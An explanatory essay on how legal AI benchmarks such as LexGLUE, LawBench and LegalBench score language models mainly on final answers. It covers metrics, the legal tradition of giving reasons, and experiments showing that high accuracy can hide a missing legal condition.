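# Why most legal AI benchmarks score only the final answer, and what that leaves unverified about legal reasoning

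## Legal reasoning and the ways a benchmark can score it

Legal benchmarks are standard question sets that measure how well language models handle law. For most of them, researchers collect questions, store a correct answer to each, and count how often a model's answer matches. The best known are LexGLUE and LegalBench in English, LawBench in Chinese, and LEXTREME, which covers the official languages of the European Union. In *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects* (November 2025), Yu, Lin and colleagues object that most legal benchmarks reduce legal reasoning to single-label or multi-label classification, in which a text gets exactly one category from a fixed list, or any number of them. They argue that the scores therefore measure final answers but not the quality of the reasoning, so nobody can verify whether a model reasons as a human does.

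Yu and colleagues made this complaint while introducing their own benchmark, MSLR, which compares a model's written steps with the steps in Chinese insider trading decisions. That gave them an incentive to find fault with existing benchmarks, so the complaint deserves a careful look. They also argue that existing benchmarks mix questions of memory ("What is Article 180 of the Criminal Law?") with questions of inference ("Is the defendant liable?"), and that some test the steps of an analysis separately, on unrelated material, so a model never has to work through one case from start to finish.

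The format they object to is still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a model report from August, includes LegalBench among its tests and describes the format of the benchmark's 162 tasks as "primarily classification".

### Labels, accuracy and F1

Researchers call the stored answer a label. In one *LegalBench* task, Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023) give the model a contract clause and ask whether the clause lets one party audit the other's books, records or premises. The label is Yes or No.

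Suppose a test has 100 such clauses, 10 of them labeled Yes. A model answers Yes 12 times and is right on 6 of those. It has found 6 of the 10 audit clauses, missed 4, raised 6 false alarms, and correctly answered No on the remaining 84.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that match the label: 6 plus 84 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of the model's Yes answers that are right, 6 out of 12, or 50%. Recall is the share of the real audit clauses that the model found, 6 out of 10, or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either of the two is low:

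$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 + 0.6} \approx 0.55$$

Now take a program that cannot read at all and answers No every time.

| | The model | Always "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Recall on audit clauses | 60% | 0% |
| F1 on audit clauses | 0.55 | 0 |

The 90% in the right-hand column is the majority-class baseline, the score that anyone can get by always giving the most common answer. An accuracy figure means very little until it stands next to that baseline. This is why many legal benchmarks report F1 instead, often as macro-F1, which averages the F1 of every category with equal weight so that rare categories count as much as common ones. (Micro-F1 pools all the decisions first, and common categories dominate it.)

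*Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026) gives no partial credit on multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. If the right answer is A and C, a model that answers only A gets zero, as does one that answers A, B and C. This scoring is strict about the answer but ignores the explanation. A model that answers A and C gets full credit even if its reasoning is absurd, while one that explains well why A applies still gets zero if it omits C.

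Accuracy and F1 are calculated only from the model's final answers and the labels. Yu and colleagues call what they measure end-task accuracy, a convenient name for all label-matching scores. They also classify ROUGE as outcome-oriented. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a generated text shares with a reference text, so it covers more of what the model wrote, but it can't distinguish a sound inference from an unsound one in similar words.

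### Several routes to California

American law students learn to set out an analysis in four steps: Issue, Rule, Application and Conclusion (IRAC). Guha and colleagues explain the steps with an invented company, BusinessMart.

Amy sues BusinessMart, a large manufacturer, in federal court. She relies on diversity jurisdiction, the power of federal courts to hear disputes between citizens of different states. For this purpose, a corporation is a citizen of both the state that incorporated it and the state where it has its "principal place of business". BusinessMart sells most of its goods in Texas and has a factory in Florida. Its headquarters are in California, where its chief executive and board work.

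The issue is where BusinessMart has its principal place of business. The rule, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), is that a company's principal place of business is where its high-level officers direct, control and coordinate its activities. Lower courts had nicknamed this place the "nerve center". To apply the rule, a lawyer notes that the chief executive and board members are such officers and that they run the company from California. The conclusion is that BusinessMart's principal place of business is in California.

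A benchmark that stores only the conclusion gives full marks for the answer "California". A model can reach that answer by applying the *Hertz* rule, or by wrongly believing that a company's principal place of business is wherever its board meets. The Court said that headquarters count only if they are the real center of control, "not simply an office where the corporation holds its board meetings", such as one to which directors and officers have traveled for the occasion (*Hertz Corporation v. Friend*, edited for students by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013). BusinessMart's board works at the real headquarters, so both rules give the same answer.

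Or the model can guess. The facts name three states, so a blind guess succeeds one time in three.

Answer-only scoring does detect a wrong rule whenever that rule and the right one give different answers on the facts. Before *Hertz*, some courts looked at where a company did most of its business. For BusinessMart that would probably mean Texas, where it sells most of its goods, and the benchmark would mark "Texas" wrong. The same scoring would detect the board-meeting rule if the board instead flew to Nevada for its meetings while the chief executive and the other officers still ran the company from California, because that rule would then give Nevada.

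Adding questions to a benchmark makes a high score less likely to be the result of luck. Someone guessing blindly among three options has about one chance in 59,000 of getting ten questions in a row right. But if a wrong rule gives the same answer as the right one on every question in the test, a thousand more questions of the same kind would leave it undetected.

A model can also reach the right answer without using any law. It may have seen the question and its answer in training, which is known as contamination, or the answer may appear in the text it is given. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) examines benchmarks whose labels come from the records that courts publish with their decisions. If the decision given to the model states the label, high accuracy measures the ability to find it rather than the legal understanding the task's name suggests. One check in the study is to delete the label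 names from the documents and ask the same model the same question again.

### Why courts give reasons

In the *Hertz* litigation, two rules gave different answers on the same facts. The car rental company had its headquarters in New Jersey, but California had 273 of its 1,606 rental locations and about $811 million of its $4.371 billion in revenue, more than any other state. The District Court compared business activity state by state and concluded that Hertz was a Californian company. The Supreme Court rejected that test and set the decision aside. It noted that Hertz's evidence pointed to New Jersey, but sent the case back so that the employees had a fair chance to argue their case under the correct rule. If the District Court had written only "California", the justices could not have seen which test it had used.

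English courts have explained the same thinking at length, and Hill (2026) collects the main passages in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*. In *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, the trial judge had to choose between conflicting experts and preferred the defendants' experts, but the 29-page judgment never explained why. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial solely because the reasons were inadequate. The judge may well have reached the right result, but neither the losing side nor the appeal court could tell.

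In *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002), the Court of Appeal reviewed the justifications that judges and scholars had offered for why judges should give reasons. The losing party needs to know why it lost to decide whether to appeal. The appeal court needs to see how the judge resolved the issues that were vital to the result. The parties and the public are more likely to accept a decision that comes with an explanation. Having to write reasons also "concentrates the mind", which makes a soundly based decision more likely. The court's more recent guidance, in *GLAS SAS (London Branch) v European Topsoho SARL & Ors*, is that judges should usually concentrate on why the losing party's case fails, partly because doing so helps to ensure rigour.

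Later cases depend on reasons too. ICLR, a law-reporting body, explains in its glossary entry *Reasons* that a judge's reasons on questions of law, if critical to the decision, form the *ratio decidendi*, the part of the case that serves as precedent. A company based in Ohio can use the nerve center rule as precedent, but not the answer "California".

Yu and colleagues draw on this tradition when they write that legal decisions need "reasoned elaboration", meaning defensible, well-justified logic as well as a correct outcome. The phrase belongs to the legal process school, a movement in American legal thought of the 1950s and 1960s. The school took its name from teaching materials that Henry Hart and Albert Sacks put together in 1958. Eskridge and Frickey recount the history of these materials in *The Making of the Legal Process*.

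Courts do not always give reasons, and the law does not always require them to. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, call reason-giving a hallmark of judging but note that many decisions come without detailed reasons, or without any. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), which FindLaw reproduces, the US Supreme Court said that "judicial decisions are reasoned decisions", but added that a judge sometimes just writes "granted" or "denied" on a motion and relies on context to make the reasons clear. Under *Flannery*, too, how much a judge must explain depends on the case. If the only question is which witness is telling the truth, it may be enough for the judge to say which one they believe, but if the two sides have exchanged reasons and analysis, the judge has to engage with them.

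Answer-only scoring suits some legal questions. A lawyer reviewing a stack of contracts might just tick a box to record whether a clause grants a right to audit, and a benchmark that scores that answer measures something useful. But no court would accept an unexplained yes or no on whether a trader is liable for insider dealing.

### Three claims behind one score

A high score on a legal benchmark can lead people to claim that the model's answers are right, that it gives good legal reasons for them, or that it reaches its answers the way a lawyer would. People easily move from one claim to the next, but each needs different evidence.

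Label matching is the proper kind of evidence for the claim that a model's answers are right. It needs correct labels, enough questions to rule out luck, a comparison with the majority-class baseline, and some check that the answers were not in the training data or the input. It also needs questions that have a right answer. Guha and colleagues limit LegalBench to such questions, which excludes much of what lawyers are paid to argue about, and they acknowledge that the benchmark does not help where "reasonable minds may differ".

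Someone has to read a model's written reasons to support a claim that they are good. Guha and colleagues do this for some LegalBench tasks, which makes the benchmark a partial exception to the complaint from Yu and colleagues. In their example, Alice sells Bob her bike for $50, and the model must decide whether the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a body of American commercial law that covers sales of goods, or the common law governs the contract. The answer is the UCC. A test of the conclusion scores only that answer, while in a test of the application graders also mark the explanation, once for correctness and once for analysis. An explanation is correct if it has no misstated rule, misstated fact, wrong outcome, logical error or arithmetical error. It contains analysis if it draws the inferences that connect the facts to the rule. An explanation that gives only the facts, the rule that the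 UCC governs goods, and the result is correct but contains no analysis, because it leaves out the inference that a bike is a good.

This sort of marking needs a standard, which can be either reference reasoning (an expert's or a court's analysis, broken into steps) or a rubric (a list of specific points to check one by one). It also needs graders who agree with each other, since otherwise the score depends on who did the marking.

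The claim that the model reasons as a lawyer does is the hardest to support, and good written reasons do not establish it. A model could choose "California" because of a loose association and then write a flawless *Hertz* analysis. To find out, researchers have to change a fact that matters under the rule, the rule itself, or the written steps, and see whether the answer changes as it should. The degree to which written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer is called faithfulness. Even if the written reasoning is faithful, researchers still need to compare it with how lawyers think, which may differ from what lawyers write.

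Courts have a similar problem with human judges. In *GLAS*, the Court of Appeal allowed a judge correcting the transcript of a judgment to add reasoning that the judge had in mind but omitted by mistake, but not justifications invented afterwards. An appeal court cannot observe what the judge was thinking, so in practice it reviews the written reasons, and for many legal purposes good written reasons are what the parties need. The reasoning process matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a model with the next case, where the right rule and a wrong one may give different answers.

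Within two sentences, Yu and colleagues move from a claim about the written reasons, that their quality is neglected, to a claim about the process, that human-like reasoning is unverifiable. Grading the written steps, as they do in MSLR, addresses the neglect but does not by itself show whether those steps produced the answer. "Unverifiable" also overstates the limits of scoring answers, because answers about a well-chosen set of facts, like the board that flies to Nevada, can rule out at least some wrong rules.

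## What LexGLUE, LEXTREME, LawBench and LegalBench score, and why

Yu and colleagues' complaint is mostly right about the four best-known benchmarks, judging by what each stores as the right answer and how researchers compare a model's output with it. But LawBench includes some free writing, and Guha and colleagues had someone with legal training grade the explanations for a small part of LegalBench.

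### Sorting documents: LexGLUE and LEXTREME

*LexGLUE* (Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues, 2021) combines seven English datasets. In six, the model assigns labels to a text, and the seventh is a multiple-choice test.

| Dataset | What the model reads | What it has to give | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR, Task A | The facts of a case at the European Court of Human Rights | The articles of the human rights convention that the state violated, if any | 10 |
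| ECtHR, Task B | The same facts | The articles that the state allegedly violated, if any | 10 |
| SCOTUS | A US Supreme Court opinion | Its issue area, such as criminal procedure | 14 |
| EUR-LEX | A European Union law | Its subject headings | 100 |
| LEDGAR | A provision from a contract | Its main topic | 100 |
| UNFAIR-ToS | A sentence from an online platform's terms of service | The types of unfair term in it, if any | 8 |
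| CaseHOLD | Part of a US court decision, with the summary of a cited ruling removed | The missing summary | 5 |

The metrics are micro-F1 and macro-F1 throughout.

One of the human rights cases concerns a book about the Basque Country, *Euskadi at war*, which an association published in 1987. The French interior ministry banned it the next year because it said the book promoted separatism and was likely to threaten public order. The model receives these facts, and the stored answer is two labels, the right to a fair trial and freedom of expression. The Court's judgment explains how it got from the facts to its findings, but the dataset leaves that explanation out of both the question and the answer. A model could output "freedom of expression" just by associating that label with book bans.

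Chalkidis and colleagues ran a test that gives some idea of how far such associations go. Alongside several neural networks, they tried a much simpler program that uses only the frequency of words and of phrases up to three words long. On the Supreme Court task, it reached a micro-F1 of 74.0, above all five general-purpose networks (68.3 to 72.9) but below two networks trained on legal text (76.4 and 76.6). On CaseHOLD, it scored 22.4, barely above the 20 expected from random guessing among five choices, while the best network reached 75.4.

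Two tests can both score only the final answer and still require very different skills. On the Supreme Court task, vocabulary is nearly enough to tell that an opinion is about criminal procedure, so a high score is weak evidence of legal reasoning of any kind. A high score on CaseHOLD is better evidence, because at least one shortcut, relying on vocabulary, is almost no help in finding the ruling that fits a passage.

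LEXTREME followed in 2023 and extended the approach to more languages. General multilingual benchmarks such as XTREME, which covers 40 languages, already existed, but *One Law, Many Languages* (2023) points out that they contained no legal data. *MultiLegalPile* (2023) lists 12 datasets in LEXTREME: five single-label, three multi-label and four for named-entity recognition, which means marking the names of people, organizations, places and so on in a text. The survey *Computational Law* (2025) counts 11 datasets, in 24 languages. The counts may differ because one dataset supplies two tasks.

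The named-entity datasets include Greek and Romanian legal documents. For example, given the invented sentence "The Athens Court of Appeal ordered Maria Pappa to pay the costs", a model might have to mark "Athens Court of Appeal" as a court and "Maria Pappa" as a person. Researchers usually score such tasks with F1, counting each phrase the model marks as one answer. The tasks involve no legal argument, so there is no reasoning to grade.

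LEXTREME is also poorly suited to newer models that generate text. In preliminary experiments with such models, *LawInstruct* (2024) found that the named-entity tasks were hard to score, and that results on tasks with very many possible labels were close to random unless the models were first trained on the task itself. The project switched to LegalBench and MMLU, a general multiple-choice test.

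### Word overlap and stray numbers: LawBench

*LawBench* (Fei, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested 51 models on 20 tasks in Chinese law. It sorted the tasks into memorizing (2 tasks), understanding (10) and applying (8), the first three levels of a scheme teachers use to rank learning goals. Its scoring varies much more than LexGLUE's.

| Metric | What it compares | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | One answer with the stored answer | Knowledge questions; topic of a user's question; finding the defense argument that disputes a claim; case analysis; amount of money in a crime |
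| F1 | A set of labels with the stored set | Points of dispute; types of marital dispute; events in a judgment; applicable articles; criminal charges |
| F1 on words or phrases | Extracted text with the stored text | Reading comprehension; named entities; words that signal an event |
| F0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall | Corrections with the stored corrections | Proofreading |
| Log distance | A predicted prison term with the real one | Prison term from the article's number; prison term from the article's text |
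| ROUGE-L | Generated text with a reference text | Reciting an article; summarizing a news report; citing the article for a scenario; advising a member of the public |

Yu and colleagues' description of the format does not fit LawBench well, because only 9 of the 20 tasks are single-label or multi-label classification, but their point that nobody grades the reasoning still applies. One task describes a Mr. Zhang who ran up 14,974.52 yuan on a credit card and had not repaid it more than three months later, despite two attempts by the bank to collect. The charge is fraud, and the model has to name the relevant article of the criminal code, Article 196. Fei and colleagues tell it to give only the article number. A program then extracts the numbers from the output and compares them with the stored ones.

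A model can even lose marks by explaining its answer. In another task, a user writes that they have been separated for two years and that the other party has sued for the dowry money. The model has to choose among 20 topics, and the correct one is "Marriage and Family". The scoring program searches the output for every topic name and marks the answer wrong if it finds more than one. A model that wrote "Marriage and Family, not Debt Collection and Debt Disputes" would therefore get zero.

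The rule for scoring calculations of the money involved in a crime, by contrast, is too lenient. Because models tend to print their whole calculation, Fei and colleagues accept the answer if any number in the output matches the reference answer. A model that reaches the right total halfway through but ends on a wrong one is still marked correct.

Predicted prison terms get partial credit, with closer predictions scoring higher. The metric takes the logarithm of the gap between the predicted and real terms and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. Fei and colleagues ran this task twice, once giving the model the number of the relevant article and once giving its text. Most models did no better with the text, and GPT-4's score slipped from 82.62 to 81.91, although one might expect the text to help if models worked out the sentence from the law. Comparisons like this can reveal something about a model's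 process from its answers alone, but the evidence here is thin. The difference is small, and GPT-4 may already have known the articles. Fei and colleagues also put the article at the end of the prompt and cut long prompts off at the end, so in some cases the models may not have seen all of it.

Of the five tasks that involve free writing, only legal advice normally calls for an argument. The reference answers come from a Chinese legal consultation website and include the legal basis for the advice. Here at last is some reasoning, but the metric is ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, ignoring gaps. Suppose the reference answer is "the seller must return the deposit", and a model writes "the seller must not return the deposit". All six reference words appear in order, so recall is 6 out of 6. The model wrote seven words, so precision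 is 6 out of 7, or about 0.86:

$$F = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.86}{1 + 0.86} \approx 0.92$$

The model has given the opposite advice but scored 0.92 out of 1. The correct answer "you get your money back" would have scored 0. (The example is invented, and LawBench is in Chinese, but the score is calculated the same way.) GPT-4 scored 19.65 out of 100 on this task, which does not show whether its advice was bad or just differently worded. Fei and colleagues write that they used ROUGE-L "for convenience" and acknowledge that it cannot fully reflect how people would judge the answers.

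LawBench also averages all 20 scores into one figure, which was 52.35 for GPT-4, the best model. This average is hard to interpret because it combines a ROUGE-L of 15 for reciting articles with a log distance of 83 for prison terms, and points on the two scales aren't comparable.

### LegalBench and Alice's bicycle

Guha and colleagues released LegalBench in August 2023. They assembled its 162 tasks from 36 sources, and lawyers and legal academics wrote some of them by hand. The benchmark has 112 yes-or-no tasks, 35 multiple-choice tasks, 8 tasks that require sorting texts into several categories, and 7 open-ended tasks. Even most of the open-ended tasks require only a short answer, such as a defendant's name or the amount of tax someone owes. A tax amount counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true figure.

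A typical item gives a brand name and a product, and the model has to classify how distinctive the name is, which affects whether a company can protect it as a trademark. The name "Whirlpool" for an oven is "arbitrary", because it is a real word with no connection to ovens. "Car" for a line of automobiles is "generic". For classification tasks like this one, Guha and colleagues stopped the model's output at the end of the first line, so a model that gave its answer first had no room to explain it.

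Their usual metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the recall on each category. In the earlier example of audit clauses, the model's balanced accuracy would be the average of 60% (6 of 10 audit clauses) and 93% (84 of 90 other clauses), or about 77%. The program that always outputs No would get 50%.

LegalBench's hearsay task shows how much well-chosen questions can reveal from answers alone. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that is offered to prove that what it says is true. If a witness repeats someone's shout of "your brakes don't work" to show that the driver was warned, not that the brakes were faulty, it isn't hearsay. LegalBench groups its hearsay questions by the part of the rule that decides them.

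| Type of question | Number | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hearsay | 29 | 97% | 97% |
| Conduct that communicates nothing (not hearsay) | 19 | 100% | 100% |
| Statement made in court (not hearsay) | 14 | 57% | 93% |
| Gesture that makes a statement (hearsay) | 12 | 33% | 75% |
| Statement introduced for another purpose (not hearsay) | 20 | 25% | 45% |

GPT-4 recognized nearly all the ordinary hearsay but got fewer than half of the questions in the bottom row right. We would expect this pattern if it often called an out-of-court statement hearsay without considering why the party had introduced it. The groups are small, and Guha and colleagues warn against treating the results as rigorous statistics, but an overall score for the task would have hidden the pattern.

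On its rule-application tasks, LegalBench also grades explanations for correctness and analysis, as described earlier. The grader worked from an answer guide that lists the inferences each question requires and describes common mistakes. For the sale of Alice's bicycle, Guha and colleagues compare three explanations.

| Answer | Reason | Correct? | Analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common law | The common law governs all goods | No, this misstates the rule | No |
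| UCC | The UCC governs goods | Yes | No, the step from bike to goods is missing |
| UCC | A bike is a good, and the UCC governs all goods | Yes | Yes |

Scoring only the answer would catch the mistake in the top row but give the other two explanations the same mark. The difference between those two may not matter here, since few lawyers would write out that a bike counts as goods, but in a harder case the whole dispute might be about the missing step.

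Another example shows a right answer with a bad reason. Sophia, from Nebraska, sues Ava, from Washington, for $34,000. A federal court can hear a dispute between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the court could not hear the case and that the amount was too small. But it also wrote that the parties were not "diverse" because they came from different states, when that is what makes them diverse. In a case worth $100,000, the same mistake could have produced the wrong answer.

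Guha and colleagues graded explanations from three models. They report scores for the outcomes on the same tasks separately:

| | Right outcome | Correct explanation | Explanation with analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.9 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| Claude-1 | 79.5 | 61.4 | 59.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.0 | 58.5 | 44.2 |

GPT-3.5 scored almost 20 points lower on explaining the outcome without an error than on getting it right, and 34 points lower on giving an adequate analysis. These gaps are approximate because the outcome scores use different metrics, the prompts for explanations differed, and for six of the tasks the grader read a sample of only 30 explanations. Incorrect explanations also fail on analysis automatically, so the last column can never exceed the one before it. Still, the table is direct evidence that outcome scores overstated the quality of these models' written reasons, though less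 for GPT-4 than for the two weaker models. About a quarter of GPT-3.5's error-free explanations lacked analysis, compared with about 3% of GPT-4's.

LegalBench grades reasoning only on its rule-application tasks, which make up about 7% of the benchmark. The original study did this for 3 of its 20 models and limited each explanation to 150 or 300 tokens (word fragments). The paper gives the number of rule-application tasks as 16 in one place and 12 in another. Twelve is almost certainly right, because the paper lists 12 by name and only the task counts given with that figure add up to the benchmark's total of 162.

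### LegalBench scores in October 2026

Most people now see LegalBench reported as a single percentage. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* lists the accuracy, price and speed of 149 models, but has no column for correct explanations or for analysis. On October 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%.

In the original 2023 LegalBench results, GPT-4's scores on the five task types that did not involve explanations average about 77%. The setups may differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of the improvement since then came early. A March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro still scores 84.32%, about four points behind the leader, but ranks 33rd. Researchers describe a benchmark like this as close to saturation because new models are crowded near the top and the test no longer distinguishes them very well.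 LegalBench has about 91,000 questions, an average of 563 per task. Even if Vals AI ran all of them, chance alone would move a score by about 0.1 points, so the 0.05-point gap between the top two models is meaningless.

*One Law, Many Languages* reports that GLUE, the general language benchmark that inspired LexGLUE, also became obsolete soon after stronger models such as BERT arrived.

A score close to 90% shows that current models are good at this kind of question, which includes a lot of practical work such as identifying contract clauses. But the average doesn't show which tasks account for the 11% of answers marked wrong. In 2023, GPT-4 scored over 95% on recognizing questions about immigration, traffic law or estates, but only 47.8% on multiple-choice questions about merger agreements, and an average can hide a similar spread today. Some of the errors may also be mistakes in the labels,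 and models may have memorized some of the right answers, because about 100 of the tasks use datasets that were on the web before LegalBench existed and the others have now been public for years.

The leaderboard reports only accuracy, so it also doesn't show whether explanations have improved as much as answers. GPT-4's small gap in 2023 makes it plausible that they have, but someone would have to grade the explanations of current models to find out.

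### Why labels won

Chalkidis and colleagues write that before LexGLUE, resources for legal language processing were scattered, and researchers studying the same task used different metrics. Companies were announcing high-performing legal products with almost no independent testing. GLUE offered a solution by putting several datasets in one place with fixed metrics, so that anyone could run a model and compare its score with everyone else's. This works best when the answers are labels. Even if a score covers only the answer, it is much more useful than a company's claims about its own product because outsiders can reproduce it.

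The models of the time could not explain their answers. Those that Chalkidis and colleagues tested, such as BERT, end in a layer that produces a number for each possible label. They write no text, so only their choice of labels could be graded. *MultiLegalPile* still dealt with models of this type in 2023, and it gives the lack of established legal benchmarks for generated text as one reason for choosing LexGLUE and LEXTREME.

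These networks also needed thousands of examples to learn each task. Partly for this reason, LexGLUE excluded datasets with fewer than about 5,000 documents, and its training sets run from 5,000 examples to 60,000. Paying lawyers to write 60,000 reference analyses was impractical, but courts and public offices had already produced labels in their ordinary work. The European Court of Human Rights records which articles it found violated, and the EU's Publications Office tags every EU law with subject headings. Such labels cost researchers almost nothing, and they carry authority because the Court's own record of which articles it found violated, for example, is hard to dispute.

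Labels cost far more when lawyers have to produce them. Guha and colleagues cite an estimate of $2 million for a set of 500 annotated contracts, or $4,000 per contract. That estimate covers marking clauses. Breaking an expert's or a court's reasoning into steps, as Yu and colleagues did for MSLR, is more demanding. Chalkidis and colleagues wanted several legal experts to relabel part of LexGLUE, to measure how well people do and how often they agree, but noted that the cost would be high.

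LexGLUE deliberately simplifies its tasks so that newcomers and general-purpose models can attempt all of them. It cuts about 12,500 topics for contract provisions to the 100 most common, and the 66 articles of the human rights convention to the 10 that a state can violate and that depend on the facts of the case. It leaves out searches for relevant case law, which require a system to process several long documents and need different metrics. It also leaves out CUAD, a set of 510 contracts in which the model has to find the passage that answers a question. The paper reports that models scored only about 10% to 20% on CUAD and that the annotations were inconsistent, with a short name marked as the answer in one contract and a long phrase in another. Each of these decisions is sensible, but together they favor tasks with tidy labels over tasks closer to lawyers' daily work.

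By the time LegalBench was published, models could write explanations, and the main obstacle to scoring them had become the time it took to read them. Running 20 models on 91,000 questions produces about 1.8 million outputs. If each included an explanation that took one minute to grade, one grader would need about 30,000 hours, or 15 years of full-time work. Guha and colleagues graded fewer than 2,000 explanations. A program can compare 1.8 million answers with their labels very quickly, give the same marks every time, and be rerun whenever a new model comes out.

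LegalBench also avoids disputes over scoring by using only questions with one correct answer. Guha and colleagues based their trademark questions on exercises from textbooks and study guides, and expect a student of intellectual property law to get most of them right. They doubt that any lawyer would need a model's help with such questions, but include them because they make progress in reasoning easy to measure. On harder questions, a low score might only mean that the model and the person who wrote the label disagreed about the law.

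Of these reasons, only the inability of older models to write explanations no longer applies. Lawyers' time is still expensive. In 2023, Fei and colleagues were already considering using language models to grade LawBench's written answers, which would remove most of that expense if the models grade reliably.

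## Experiments in which the correct legal rule is known

A researcher who writes a legal rule and generates cases from it knows the right answer to each one. The researcher can also choose cases on which a particular wrong rule gives a wrong answer, as in the example of the board that flies to Nevada. Researchers were using this method with small neural networks more than thirty years ago.

### A benefit for hospital visits

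Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A claimant had to meet six conditions:

- be at least 60 (women) or 65 (men)
- have paid contributions in four of the last five years
- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than £3,000 in capital
- live within 50 miles of the hospital if the patient was staying there, or farther away if the patient was an out-patient

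A program generated 2,400 cases, each with 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. Half the claimants were eligible. Bench-Capon made equal numbers of the ineligible claimants fail each of the six conditions and set the other facts at random, so most failed several conditions. Three networks were trained on these cases without being given the rules. They classified 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of 2,000 new cases correctly.

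Bench-Capon then varied the claimant's age while keeping the other five conditions satisfied. Two of the networks accepted claimants of practically any age. The third used age to some extent but set the gap between men and women at 15 years instead of 5, and it scored lowest of the three. None of the networks used the distance condition.

### How to score 99% with a condition missing

A claimant either meets or fails each of six conditions, which gives 2⁶ = 64 combinations. One of them is full eligibility, so there are 63 ways to be ineligible. Suppose half the cases in a test are eligible and the rest are spread evenly over those 63 ways. A model that applies five conditions correctly and ignores the sixth makes a mistake only when the sixth is the sole condition that fails, which is one way in 63:

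$$1 - 0.5 \times \frac{1}{63} \approx 99.2\%$$

Now suppose every ineligible case fails exactly one condition. The ignored condition decides a sixth of them:

$$1 - 0.5 \times \frac{1}{6} \approx 91.7\%$$

A model that ignores two conditions would score 97.6% on the first test and 83.3% on the second, with no change to the model itself.

Bench-Capon's cases were not spread as evenly, but he estimated accuracy in much the same way. He had built 400 of the ineligible cases to fail one of the two neglected conditions. A network that applied the other four would reject half of those 400 on one condition, half of the remainder on the next, and so on until only 25 were left. It would wrongly accept those 25, giving it about 99% accuracy on the full 2,400 cases. When he tested the networks on cases that failed only one condition, their scores dropped to between 72% and 77%.

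Bench-Capon wrote that "success is no guide as to the correctness of the rationale". A shortcut that scores 99% on a test differs from the true rule on one test case in a hundred. That score doesn't limit how often the two differ on cases drawn in another way, and here a different draw raised the error rate to about one in four.

The easy test may also be the less realistic one. Bench-Capon thought that people mostly claim a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, so real applicants would tend to fail on one or two conditions, not on most of them. He didn't consider this argument conclusive.

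### More data and two more rules

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software. They used two types of data: type A, which is the original kind, and type B, in which each ineligible case fails exactly one condition. They also built test sets in which only one condition could decide the outcome. The table gives their results for the simplest network, averaged over 50 runs.

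| Test set | Trained on 2,400 type A cases | Trained on 50,000 type A cases | Trained on 50,000 type B cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Type B | 72.4% | 81.0% | 98.5% |
| Only age and sex matter | 52.1% | 60.2% | 98.5% |
| Only distance and type of patient matter | 50.1% | 64.4% | 97.2% |

A reader who saw only the top row would have no reason to prefer one network over another. In the bottom row, the left-hand network does no better than a coin toss. Training on twenty times as much data of the same kind helped only a little, whereas the network learned both conditions from type B data.

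A network that ignored two conditions completely should still score 83.3% on type B cases. This network scored 72.4%, so it must have handled some of the other four conditions badly as well.

The other two domains were Dutch tort law and a simplified benefit with only the age and distance conditions. On the simplified benefit, the networks learned both conditions and scored about 98% or more on nearly every test. This is probably because there are only three ways to fail at least one of two conditions, so ignoring one would lower accuracy by about 17 percentage points on evenly spread cases, compared with 0.8 points when there are six conditions.

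In the tort law experiment, ten yes-or-no facts determine whether someone must repair damage they caused, which makes 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on all of them were perfect or nearly so. Networks trained on about a third of them still scored 98% to 99% on the general test. But one condition is that the act must be imputable to the person, meaning roughly that the law can hold them responsible for it. Steging and colleagues report that the networks wrongly found imputability in 87.5% of the dedicated cases where it was missing. (They also report 91% to 94% accuracy on that dedicated set, which would put the error rate on those cases between about half and three-quarters. Even half would be a serious failure for a general score of 98% to hide.)

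These older networks had at most a few dozen internal nodes, read no text, and had to infer the law from examples, whereas a language model can usually read the rule in its prompt. The percentages are not evidence about current models, but the arithmetic applies to any model and any test.

The dedicated test sets also provide a reply to Yu and colleagues. Although only answers are scored, the sets exposed the missing conditions in networks that could not explain their answers. Well-chosen cases can therefore test which rule a model follows without anyone reading its reasoning, but somebody has to know the rule and think of the shortcut beforehand. Bench-Capon could tell that the networks had missed two conditions only because he had written all six.

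### Changing the one fact that decides the case

The same group later tested language models on generated cases. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025), the rule is to believe a witness unless someone testifies that the witness is lying. Alice says the train is late, Bob says Alice is lying, and so on, for up to 25 witnesses. Believing Alice is the right answer only when the chain has an odd number of witnesses.

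GPT-4o scored 72%. It did well on chains with an odd number of witnesses and badly on chains with four or more witnesses when the number was even. This pattern, which is visible from the answers alone, shows that it habitually accepted the first witness's statement. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, got all 75 of its chains right but made mistakes on harder puzzles in which several witnesses accused Alice.

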